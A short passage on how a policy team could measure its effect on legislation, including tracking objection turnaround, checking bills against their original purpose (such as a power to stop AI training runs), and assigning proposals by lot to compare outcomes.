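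A team could predict failure perfectly and never improve a bill, so as well as forecast accuracy, it should track how many days an objection takes to reach the drafter and how often an office repeats the objection after a revision. Outside readers who haven't followed the negotiations can compare the final text with the statement of purpose from the first month. A bill that passes without the power to stop a training run would count as a failure for this proposal, even if it did some good.

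To find out whether its work changed anything, the team needs to compare the proposals it worked on with similar ones it didn't. Most organisations will have more ideas than they can handle in a year. If the team had eight good proposals and could take on only four, it could choose the four by lot and let the rest proceed without its help. Two years later, it could count how many in each group had found a sponsor and kept their purpose. Eight proposals would be too few for a firm answer, but several organisations could pool their results.
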